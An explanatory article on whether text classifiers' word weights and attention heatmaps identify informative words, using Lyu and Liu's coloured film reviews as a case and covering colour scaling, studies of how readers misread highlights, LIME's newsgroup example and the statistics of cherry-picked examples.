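# Checking whether a text classifier's word weights pick out informative words

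## What are word weights, and what does it mean for them to be right?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Two tasks that researchers have long used are sentiment classification, such as deciding whether a film reviewer liked the film, and topic classification, such as filing a news article under sport or business. While choosing a class, many classifiers compute a number for each word, called a word weight, which people readily interpret as the word's importance.

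Researchers who build a new classifier often print a few of its weights as a sign that it has learned something sensible. *Combine Convolution with Recurrent Networks for Text Classification* (Lyu and Liu, 2020) is a typical example. After measuring their neural classifier's accuracy on six datasets, Lyu and Liu coloured the words of two film reviews by weight and listed ten highly weighted words from news articles for each of four topics. They took these examples as support for the view that the model can pick out "informative words". Whether the examples support that view depends on what a weight is and what "informative" means, and both are less settled than they seem.

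Five public datasets recur in this line of work:

- MR (Movie Review): 10,662 single sentences from film reviews, each either positive or negative.
- IMDB: 50,000 whole film reviews, again positive or negative.
- SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank): 10,662 film-review sentences with grades from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).
- AG News: news articles in four classes (World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech).
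- 20 Newsgroups: about 20,000 messages from 20 online discussion groups.

The same dataset name can refer to different tasks. Lyu and Liu merge the newsgroups into four broad categories, while Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, use only the hockey and baseball groups and classify posts as one or the other. Scores on "20 Newsgroups" may therefore not be comparable between papers.

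### From words to a class

A neural classifier first replaces each word with a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that training adjusts. It then has to boil a text of any length down to one vector of fixed length, and the simplest way is to average. For a text $X$ with $|X|$ words and word vectors $v_w$, the Neural Bag-of-Words model computes

$$z = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{w \in X} v_w, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b).$$

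The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ turn the average into one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the word vectors together so that the correct class gets a higher probability.

In a plain average "the" counts as much as "dreadful". Sheikh, Illina and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Word Importance with the Neural Bag-of-Words Model*, changed that with one extra learned vector, $a$. Their model, NBOW2, gives each word the weight

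$$\alpha_w = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v_w \cdot a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v_w \cdot a}}, \qquad z = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{w \in X} \alpha_w v_w.$$

Each vocabulary word $w$ has a single weight $\alpha_w$ between 0 and 1, which is the same wherever the word occurs. On MR, "a", "on", "it", "for" and "there" had the lowest weights, and "staid", "inflated" and "softens" had higher ones. A high weight marks a word as useful for the task but doesn't indicate whether it favours a good review or a bad one. Sheikh and colleagues left separate weights for each class to future work.

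A fixed weight also cannot change with context. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a negative film review whose sentiment depends on the phrase "very little positive". NBOW2 would give "positive" the same weight there as in an enthusiastic review.

Attention weights do react. They belong to positions in one particular text. The network computes a relevance score $s_t$ for each position $t$ and applies softmax across the positions, and the results serve as shares in an average of the positions' vectors $h_t$:

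$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so their size depends on the length of the text. The average share is 0.05 in a 20-word sentence and 0.0025 in a 400-word message, where a weight of 0.05 would be 20 times the average. Lyu and Liu use this kind of weight, but their model learns several sets of shares for each text (they tried between 5 and 30), on the theory that different sets can capture different aspects of a review.

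The oldest kind of weight comes from linear classifiers, which need no word vectors at all. Let $x_w$ be the number of times word $w$ occurs in the text. The score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_w \beta_{w,c}\, x_w.$$

Each coefficient $\beta_{w,c}$ applies to one word and one class, and it can be positive or negative. For example, "goalkeeper" can raise the score for sport and lower the score for business. A reader can work out exactly how much a word added to a score from its coefficient and count, which isn't possible with either of the other two kinds of weight.

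### A weight is not a contribution

Suppose an NBOW2-style model is classifying the sentence "a brilliant but dull film", and its output layer reduces each word's vector to a single number, the word's value, which is positive if the word favours a good review. The sentence's score is the average of weight times value over its words, and a score above zero means "positive".

| Word | Value | Weight | Weight × value | Gradient | Leave-one-out |
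|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.045 |
| brilliant | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.855 |
| but | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.045 |
| dull | −3 | 0.9 | −2.7 | 0.18 | −0.720 |
| film | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.045 |

The products sum to 0.9, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.18, which makes the review slightly positive. The weights alone don't show how each word affects the score. "Film" has a sizeable weight but contributes nothing because its value is zero, and "brilliant" and "dull" have the same weight but push the score in opposite directions.

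The last two columns hold attribution scores, which a researcher computes after training to estimate how much a word affected one prediction. A gradient score is a derivative that measures how fast the output changes as the word's representation changes. In the toy model, the derivative with respect to a word's value is its weight divided by five, so any error in the weight for "film" also appears in its gradient. A common remedy, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls input-times-gradient, is to multiply the derivative by the representation. That gives 0.72 for "brilliant", −0.54 for "dull" and 0 for the rest, which add up to the score of 0.18. Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input entry that switches the word on, which amounts to the same product without its sign.

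A leave-one-out score needs no calculus. Remove the word, run the classifier again and record the change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Imp}(w_i; x) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the model chose for the full text $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word. The table applies the same subtraction to the raw score. Without "brilliant" the score drops to −0.675 and the verdict flips. Without "film" it rises slightly, from 0.18 to 0.225, because the sum is unchanged and there are now four words to divide by. "A" and "but" do precisely the same, although the weight of "film" is five times theirs.

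The effect of a weight depends on the model. If the five weights were attention weights, softmax would scale them to sum to 1, and the score would be 0.36. Removing "film" would then raise the score by 0.09, while removing "a" would raise it by 0.015. A word with no value of its own still takes up a share that would otherwise go to "brilliant" and "dull", so a weight on an empty word can have an effect, though a reader would hardly guess that effect from a coloured sentence.

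### What a position holds

The toy example assumes that the vector at the position of "dull" represents the word "dull". This is true of models that average word vectors but false of most others.

A recurrent network reads the text one word at a time and updates a vector, the hidden state, from the previous state and the new word. A bidirectional network does this from both ends. Lyu and Liu join the forward state, the backward state and a third vector that mixes the two, so the vector at each position can contain information from the entire review. Jain and Wallace suspect that the trouble with attention arises because the network assigns weights to hidden states that are "influenced (potentially) by all words", and researchers then display those weights over the original words. In the toy sentence, "film" comes last, so a recurrent network has already read "brilliant" and "dull", and the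 state at "film" might well reflect the sentiment of the whole sentence. A weight of 0.5 on that state would then matter a great deal, but it wouldn't show that the classifier relies on the word "film".

In Lyu and Liu's design, the relevance scores come from a convolution, a filter that slides over at most five neighbouring words. The resulting weights multiply hidden states that can draw on the full text, so a weight and the hidden state it scales are based on different stretches of text.

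Transformers, the networks behind current language models, repeat the mixing in every layer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes each hidden state as a summary of the token at that position (a word or piece of a word) and its context. Many transformer classifiers predict from the hidden state of a special token at the start of the text that corresponds to no word. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) shows the effect by scoring the tokens of film reviews in two ways. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, mostly highlighted that special token and other structural tokens. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, highlighted "wonderful" and "engaging".

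### Classifiers and word scores in 2026

A team that needs a classifier in 2026 can still train a linear model on word counts or fine-tune a transformer (continue training an existing network on labelled examples), or it can prompt a large language model to label the text.

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared all three. On AG News, with 10,000 labelled articles for training, a version of Naive Bayes, a decades-old method that amounts to one number per word and class, reached 89.1% accuracy. A prompted model with 27 billion parameters reached 89.0% and took about 13 seconds per article, while Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did best, at 93.3%. On sentiment in Amazon product reviews, the prompted model scored 97.8% and Naive Bayes 88.2%. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026)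 found a similar split when it compared fine-tuned transformers with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompted models won narrowly on IMDB and lost by about three points on AG News, at far higher cost.

Word scores now come mostly from methods outside the classifier. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the types in use: deleting or masking words, gradients, attention weights, simple models fitted around one prediction (LIME is the best known), and Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Researchers have adapted these methods to models that generate text. The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A company that rents a model through an interface can't see its gradients or attention weights, which is why Zhang and colleagues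 rely on leave-one-out scores. These require one query for the full text and one more for each word, so a 179-word film review takes 180 queries.

One way to get word weights with a single query is to ask the model for them. Wang and Dragut (2026), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, prompted GPT-4 to rate every word of a sentence from 1 to 5 by the sentiment it conveys. But the prompt concerns the sentence rather than the model's own label for it, so the ratings are closer to a separate judgment of the text than to a measurement of the classifier. Madsen and colleagues instead build the measurement into training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learns from texts with missing tokens, so it has a trained representation of a missing token to compare with the presence of a word.

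### Predictive, faithful, plausible

Whether word weights are right depends on what they are meant to describe, and Lyu and Liu's paper mixes three possibilities. Its introduction prints two technology news items with "hydrogen fuel cell" and "broadband connections" in bold as the most informative words. These are words a reader would pick, and no model chose them. The table of forty news words is meant to show that words and classes match, which is a claim about news. The conclusion makes a claim about the model, saying that the method gives insight into which words "contribute to the classification decision".

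These are separate claims, and each can be true without the others.

A word is predictive if its presence carries information about the true label. This is a fact about the data, and one can check it without any neural network. Moreo Fernández, Esuli and Sebastiani (2019), in *Learning to Weight for Text Classification*, review formulas for it, among them information gain:

$$IG = \sum_{t' \in \{t, \bar{t}\}} \ \sum_{c' \in \{c, \bar{c}\}} \Pr(t', c') \log \frac{\Pr(t', c')}{\Pr(t')\Pr(c')}.$$

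Here $t$ and $\bar{t}$ stand for texts with and without the word, and $c$ and $\bar{c}$ stand for texts inside and outside the class. The result is zero if word and class are independent.

Weights are faithful if they reflect what the model's prediction depends on, and plausible if they mark the words that a person would expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish the two. They also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any short explanation of a large network leaves something out. On their view, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for another task.

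A word can be predictive without being a plausible reason for a verdict, and an actor's name is an example. One of the MR reviews that Lyu and Liu quote praises Jack Nicholson and Kathy Bates but calls the film "an agonizing bore". Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, Bates's name appears in 100, and 80 of those are positive. The name is then a good hint, yet few people asked to mark the reason for a verdict would mark it. Its information gain is also low, about 0.003 bits, because the name is rare. A word that appears in 2,000 reviews, 60% of them positive, is a weaker hint each time it appears but has a higher information gain, about 0.007 bits, so which word is more predictive depends on the measure. If a classifier relies on Bates's name, a high weight on it is faithful, even though it looks like a mistake.

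Word weights can also be plausible without being faithful. A program could colour the words in every review using a dictionary of sentiment words. The colours would look right beside almost any classifier but would reflect nothing about it. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point with a similar invented heat-map.

The remaining two senses are predictive and faithful, and a weight can be right in one sense but not the other. Reviews contain many overlapping hints, and a classifier can do well using only some of them. If it ignores Bates's name, a high score for the name is correct about the reviews but wrong about the classifier. The reverse can happen when training data are scarce. Suppose "Tuesday" appeared in six training reviews, all of them good, and the classifier came to depend on it. A large weight on "Tuesday" would be faithful, but the word would predict nothing in the next thousand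 reviews.

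## What does a coloured example sentence show?

Lyu and Liu's first evidence that their model finds informative words is a pair of film reviews shaded by weight. This is a case visualisation, which shows one or a few texts with larger weights in darker colours. Hu (2018), in *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems*, called such heatmaps the most widely used way to evaluate attention, but judged them "better for visualization than for analysis".

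### From a review to a matrix of weights

The colours come at the end of a fairly long calculation. It starts with the filters that Lyu and Liu slide along the text, each of which produces a high value where neighbouring words fit a learned pattern. With 300 filters there are 300 values at each position, so a review of $n$ words becomes a matrix $C$ with $n$ rows and 300 columns. A second trained matrix, $W$, mixes the 300 columns down to $z$ columns, and softmax turns each of these into shares:

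$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(CW).$$

Every column of $A$ is a complete set of attention weights. Meanwhile a recurrent network produces a matrix $H$, which holds 150 numbers for each position. The model then computes

$$S = A^{\top} H,$$

so each of the $z$ rows of $S$ is an average of the rows of $H$ under a different set of weights. The output layer takes all $z$ averages and scores the classes. An MR review has about 20 words, so five sets make 100 weights per review and 30 sets make 600.

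The several sets of weights are meant for reviews that contain both praise and criticism. Lyu and Liu argue that a single set usually can't concentrate on both "a brilliant, honest performance" and "an agonizing bore" in the review of the Nicholson film. But softmax allows this, since one set could give 0.45 to "brilliant" and 0.45 to "bore".

The extra sets make each word's role harder to read off. Let $u_{c,k}$ be the output layer's coefficients for class $c$ and average $k$, and let $h_t$ be the row of $H$ at position $t$. That position adds

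$$\sum_{k=1}^{z} A_{tk}\,(u_{c,k}\cdot h_t)$$

to the score of class $c$. Each of the $z$ products in brackets can be positive, negative or close to zero. If the coefficients for one average are tiny, the corresponding column of $A$ hardly matters to the prediction, however sensible it would look in colour.

### What the two reviews support

Lyu and Liu coloured one positive and one negative review from the MR test data to "validate that our model is able to select informative words". Each review contained both positive and negative words. They concluded that "both positive and negative key words can be extracted by our method" whatever the review's label, and that the method "may capture multiple semantically meaningful components".

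Read literally, this conclusion is modest, and two pictures are enough to support it, because a claim that something "can" happen needs only one example. If a positive review has a dark colour on a word of blame, the model doesn't give large weights only to words that agree with the label, at least in that review.

To "validate" the claim that several sets of weights cover a mixed review better than one, Lyu and Liu would have needed the same reviews coloured by a model with a single set, but the smallest number in their search was five. It is also hard to think of a sensible-looking picture that would have counted against the model. If the colours had fallen only on praise in the positive review and only on criticism in the negative one, Lyu and Liu could have written that the model finds the words that support the right label.

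The pictures and caption also don't show which class the model chose, although the caption gives each review's true label. Attention weights have no sign, so a review with "brilliant" and "bore" both in dark colour looks the same whether the model classified it as positive or negative. Lyu and Liu don't explain why they picked these two reviews.

### Choices behind the colours

Anyone who draws such a picture has to make several choices that the weights don't determine. Lyu and Liu write that they "visualize the matrix A", but $A$ has at least five columns, and they don't say in their paper which column or combination of columns determines the colours.

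One set of weights might put 0.9 on "brilliant" and almost nothing on "bore", while another does the reverse. Separate pictures would show that the first set picks out praise and the second picks out criticism. Their average is about 0.45 on each word. But two identical sets with 0.45 on each word have the same average, so a picture of the average can't support a conclusion about whether different sets capture different components.

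Identical sets are a real possibility. Hu describes a penalty that some researchers add to the training objective to prevent them:

$$\lVert AA^{\top} - I \rVert_F^2,$$

where each row of $A$ is now one set of weights, $I$ is the identity matrix and the norm adds up the squares of all entries. The off-diagonal entries of $AA^{\top}$ are large when two sets favour the same words, so the penalty pushes the sets apart. The diagonal entries reach 1 only if a set puts all its weight on one word, so the penalty also sharpens each set. Lyu and Liu say that the information in their sets "should not be redundant", but the training objective they describe has no such term.

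Then there is the colour scale. Lyu and Liu gave each review its own, "to make the weights more clear". One common way to do this is to map the smallest weight in the sentence to white and the largest to full colour:

$$\text{colour}_t = \frac{\alpha_t - \min_j \alpha_j}{\max_j \alpha_j - \min_j \alpha_j}.$$

The table applies this formula to invented weights from two models for the sentence "the script feels truly dreadful". The last two columns use another common scale, which divides each weight by the largest one.

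| Word | Weight, model A | Weight, model B | Colour, A and B alike | A ÷ largest | B ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| script | 0.197 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| feels | 0.197 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| truly | 0.202 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| dreadful | 0.212 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model B gives "dreadful" eleven times the weight of "the". Model A gives "dreadful" only about 10% more weight than "the", and all its weights are within 0.012 of the 0.2 that a plain average would give each word. Yet the formula produces the same picture for both models, with "dreadful" in full colour and "the" in white. Dividing by the largest weight instead would have shown that model A's weights are nearly equal, because all five words would come out dark. Lyu and Liu don't say which scale they used.

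Scaling each sentence separately also means that colours can't be compared between sentences, since full colour can mean 0.212 in one and 0.44 in the next. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, where they coloured 150 sentences by SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values. They divided every value by 0.405, the largest in their data, so the same colour stands for the same value in every sentence. Their darkest colour still stands for 0.405 rather than 1.

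A word left white may still matter to the classifier. Softmax gives every word a weight above zero, so when the colours show attention weights, a white word is one at the bottom of the scale or below some cut-off. Other methods colour only a fixed number of words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) showed readers six words per text in one experiment, so the word ranked seventh would have been white however much it mattered.

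### "Good" and "bad" across star ratings

Lyu and Liu's figure follows an established pattern. Four years earlier, *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) presented its own coloured reviews with nearly the same sentence about validating that the model selects informative words. The paper's network uses attention to average the states of the words in each sentence into a sentence vector. It then runs a recurrent network over the sentence vectors and uses attention again to average the results into a document vector. Each word has a weight within its sentence, $p_w$, and each sentence has a weight within the document, $p_s$.

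Yang and colleagues combined the sentence weight $p_s$ and the word weight $p_w$ by colouring each word by $\sqrt{p_s}\,p_w$. They took the square root so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. For example, two words might each hold half the weight of their sentence, in sentences with weights of 0.64 and 0.04. The plain products, 0.32 and 0.02, differ by a factor of 16, but the plotted values, 0.40 and 0.10, differ by a factor of 4. The square root makes the picture easier to read but understates how unequal the weights are.

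Yang and colleagues' commentary shows how easily people can invent an explanation for the colours in a text. In their example, a customer who doesn't usually like scallops calls these ones "a-m-a-z-i-n-g". Their introduction treats this as one sentence and counts it among the two most informative in the review. When they discuss the coloured version, they say the network worked out from context that the review is positive and chose to ignore the sentence "i don't even like scallops". But a network that gave low weight to any stretch of text without a strong adjective could produce the same colours.

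But Yang and colleagues, unlike Lyu and Liu, also plotted the distribution of the weights of "good" for each star rating. They used every occurrence of the word in roughly 33,500 Yelp restaurant and business reviews, the test split of a larger set. In one-star reviews the weights of "good" cluster near zero, and they shift upwards as the rating rises. The weights of "bad" shift downwards as the rating rises.

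The plots are stronger evidence than single examples because they cover every occurrence of the word and could have shown no change with the rating. The weight of "good" rises with the rating while the weight of "bad" falls, which helps to rule out sentence length as the explanation. Attention weights are larger in short sentences, so if happy customers simply wrote shorter sentences, both weights would be expected to rise.

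The plots support the claim that the weights of these two words vary with context and follow the true rating. Yang and colleagues also say that "good" plays a more important role in reviews with higher ratings, but this doesn't follow from the weights. The network reads in both directions, so in "not good" its state at "not" can already contain the effect of "good". The prediction can therefore depend heavily on "good" even if the weight at that word's position is low. A version of the network that weighted all words and sentences equally, instead of learning the weights, was also nearly as accurate on these reviews, at 67.0% against 68.2% for the full model.

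### How people read the colours

Even if the weights are right and the colour scale is fair, readers may misread the colours. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences each from online reviews, with the words in random shades of red. The workers believed that the shades came from a sentiment classifier, and they rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. Since the shades were random, they were unrelated to a word's length or meaning, so any consistent effect of length or meaning on the 7,500 ratings had to come from the readers.

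The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly follow the colours. Several things that should have made no difference had smaller effects:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured box.
- Words with strong sentiment got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
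- A word's rating depended on how its shade ranked among the other words in the sentence.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the experiment.

The workers' comments help to explain some of these effects. One worker gave "best" a 2 because other words were a deeper red. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. The same worker gave a symbol the lowest rating because it had no colour, although this display had no real boundary between no colour and very pale colour.

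The effect of sentiment makes the model look better than it should when the example is a film review, because readers who expect "brilliant" to matter will see it as more important than its shade indicates. This effect is less certain than some of the others. When Schuff and colleagues ran a further study with 60 people and real attribution scores (integrated gradients), word length and rank mattered again but sentiment did not. A German study with 25 people and a fact-checking task confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and order, but not of rank.

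The effect of rank makes scaling by sentence a bigger problem. Readers who judge a word by comparing it with its neighbours have no reason to suspect that "dreadful" in full colour has only 10% more weight than "the" in white.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in sentences from Wikipedia, 64 with random colours and 36 with SHAP values. With random colours, the left-hand word in a phrase such as "New York" shifted its partner's rating towards its own importance. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important beside a darker one. With SHAP values the pattern changed, and the right-hand word in a phrase could shift its partner's rating either towards or away from its own importance. The direction of the bias therefore seems hard to predict, which makes it hard to correct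 for.

One remedy is to show the weights in a separate chart, with a bar for each word. When Schuff and colleagues did this, it removed the effect of word length but not the effect of rank. They also tried correcting the shades for predicted misreadings, which removed the drift over time, but word length still biased readers in a different way.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) reports a drawback of bars, which medical experts rated less useful than colour or brightness. Five experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with help from an accurate transformer (its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97). The display showed the last layer's attention weights, averaged over its parallel sets, as background colour, text brightness or bars under the words. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts' average ratings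 for the usefulness of the highlighted words ranged from about 1.6 to 2.6, with bars lowest. The model's predicted probability averaged above 4.

The experts also reported more effort with bars than with background colour (56.5 against 42.4 on a standard workload questionnaire) and more frustration (49.4 against 30.3). They were least frustrated with no highlighting (27.8), perhaps only because they knew the plain interface. Five people are too few to settle which display is best. The low ratings may mean that the colours are a poor way to show the weights or that the weights are a poor guide to the study type, and the study can't separate these two causes.

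Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 lay readers to compare highlighted words with explanatory sentences written by a language model, for a classifier that detects fake reviews. The sentences did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. Fake reviews are a hard case for highlighting because they use much the same words as genuine ones, and Naveed and colleagues accept that highlights work better for tasks such as sentiment, where classes have their own vocabulary. They also built the sentences around cues that ten interviewees said they look for, and a text that repeats people's own reasoning can be convincing without being faithful to the classifier.

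### Faults that pictures expose

Coloured examples are at their most useful when they look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christian one, and it reached 94% accuracy on test messages. They then coloured individual messages with LIME, the method they introduced in the same paper. LIME deletes random words from a text many times, runs the classifier on each shortened version $x'$, and fits a simple linear model by minimising

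$$\sum_{x'} \pi(x')\,\bigl(f(x') - g(x')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for a class, $g$ is the linear model, which may use only a few words, and $\pi$ gives more influence to versions close to the original. The colours represent the coefficients of $g$. Because these coefficients have signs, LIME can use one colour for words that favour Christianity and another for words that favour atheism.

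In one message the coloured words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested the classifier on 819 web pages for each class. It scored 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They removed many of the misleading words by hand and trained a second version, which scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first on the newsgroup messages (88.6%).

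The coloured message didn't prove any of this, but it showed the researchers what to count and test, which the accuracy figure had not. Reading the raw messages might not have helped either. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing the problem.

In another test, crowdworkers without training in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, for six messages with six coloured words each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each way of making and selecting the explanations. Most workers chose the better classifier under every method, even though the worse one had higher test accuracy. More of them chose correctly when an algorithm had picked the messages to cover many different words than when the messages were random.

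In another experiment, workers improved the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each looked at ten messages with ten coloured words per message, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of these ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which made 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

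The third experiment used photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as a possible cue. After they saw which parts of each image had influenced the prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

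The faults in all three experiments were obvious once they were visible, because nobody thinks that snow makes an animal a wolf or that the word "Posting" makes a writer an atheist. Readers might notice the same kind of fault in a film-review classifier that relies on "Bates", but if a classifier relied on "powerful" because the word happened to appear in a few good training reviews, its coloured sentence would look reasonable.

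## How much can a few chosen examples prove?

A single coloured message was enough to make Ribeiro and colleagues doubt their newsgroup classifier, because one example can reveal a fault. Showing that a model usually picks out sensible words takes more than that. How much two good-looking reviews prove depends on how many others would have looked as good, and on how the authors found these two.

### Two ways to find two reviews

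Suppose that a judge can sort coloured texts into sensible and not sensible, and let $q$ be the share of test texts whose colours are sensible. If an author looks through $n$ texts, the chance of finding at least two sensible ones is

$$1 - (1-q)^n - nq(1-q)^{n-1}.$$

The subtracted terms are the chances of finding no good examples and of finding exactly one. If a poor model has $q = 0.1$, its colours make sense in only one text in ten. For 50 texts the two terms are then 0.005 and 0.029, so the author has a 97% chance of finding at least two good examples. With 1,000 texts, the chance is above 99.9% even if $q$ is only 0.01.

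Random examples are worth far more. If the author draws $k$ texts at random, the chance that all of them look sensible is $q^k$. The usual 95% lower bound on $q$ is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

$$q^k = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.05^{1/k}.$$

For any smaller $q$, an unbroken run of $k$ successes would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Random texts, all of them sensible | Share supported at 95% confidence |
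|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.22 |
| 5 | above 0.55 |
| 10 | above 0.74 |
| 59 | above 0.95 |

Solving the equation for $k$ with $q = 0.95$ gives $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95 = 58.4$, which rounds up to the 59 texts in the last row. The same 5% criterion also applies to samples with a few failures. For example, 45 sensible texts in a random sample of 50 support a share above about 0.80.

Two random texts both look sensible with probability 0.81 for a good model with $q = 0.9$ and 0.01 for the poor one, so this result favours the good model by a factor of 81. If the author instead searches 50 texts for two that look sensible, the probabilities of finding them are almost 1 and 0.97, and the factor is about 1.03. The printed figure would look the same either way, so readers can't tell whether Lyu and Liu's two film reviews are decent evidence or nearly worthless without knowing how the authors picked them.

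*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for running many tests at once, some of which will pass by chance. That correction requires knowing the number of tests, so readers of a paper with two coloured reviews can't make it unless the authors report how many reviews they looked at.

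### Picking on purpose, by accident and by rule

An author can fairly print the two best-looking reviews if the caption identifies them as the best of 50. Readers then know that the reviews are an illustration and can discount them accordingly.

Researchers can also pick favourable examples without noticing. They look at coloured texts throughout a project, while fixing bugs and comparing versions, and they remember the striking ones. They also try out different displays. With five sets of weights and two colour scales, 50 reviews make 500 possible pictures, so an author who settles on the clearest display has in effect chosen from many more than 50 pictures, and could still honestly say that they never searched for a good example.

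When a paper states how it chose its examples, readers know which texts those examples can represent. Shin, Lee and Choi (2016) did this in *Lexicon Integrated CNN Models with Attention for Sentiment Analysis*. Their classifier labels tweets as positive, neutral or negative. They started with a plain convolutional network and added scores from sentiment lexicons, which are lists of words with ratings. They also added a weight for each word, which they call attention although the weights can be negative. Their figure shows five negative tweets in colour, which they chose from the tweets that the full model got right and the plain network got wrong.

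Most authors disclose less about how they chose their examples, and knowing the rule makes the figure's limits easier to see. The rule excludes all of the full model's mistakes, so readers can't check whether the colours look just as sensible when the model is wrong. It also leaves open how Shin and colleagues chose these five tweets from all the ones that qualified.

The rule can also lead readers to give attention too much credit for the correct classification of these tweets. The colours show the attention weights, but the paper's scores suggest that most of the improvement came from the lexicons. On the tweet data, the plain network reached an average F1 of 61.6. Separate filters for the lexicon scores raised this to 63.6, and attention raised it to 63.8.

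Shin and colleagues observe that in the figure "all negative words get higher weights", and they conclude that the heatmap analysis "confirms" that attention gives their networks explanatory features. They base this conclusion about the model on five of the 3,231 negative tweets in the test set. Even if the five had been chosen at random, they would have supported only the claim that more than 55% of the negative tweets are coloured sensibly.

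### When the top examples mislead

Some rules for choosing examples leave the author no choice and still mislead. To learn what a single neuron (one of the numbers in a network's hidden state) does, researchers often collect the sentences in which its value is highest and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that neurons in BERT, an early transformer language model, can seem to encode a single, simple concept when they encode something far more complex. They found the same for linear combinations, which add up the values of several neurons in fixed proportions.

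Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A neuron may respond to something complicated that coincides with a simple theme in one dataset. A researcher with only that dataset would find the simple explanation convincing and have no evidence that it was wrong.

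The same could happen with word weights. One of Lyu and Liu's sets of weights might seem to detect praise in film reviews, but then mark "record" and "sharp" in business news because it responds to any emphatic adjective. Even a large random sample of film reviews wouldn't reveal this, since $q$ describes only the collection the sample came from.

### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiable claims

Sampling can't help if no picture would count against the claim. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this their main complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that research on neural networks relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and that pictures make this worse. A striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the graphic is accurate, and they then have less reason to check.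 Looking through pictures also leads to cherry-picking, intentional or not, and lets researchers see what they expect, as in a Rorschach inkblot test. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" by being more sceptical of a picture the more appealing it is.

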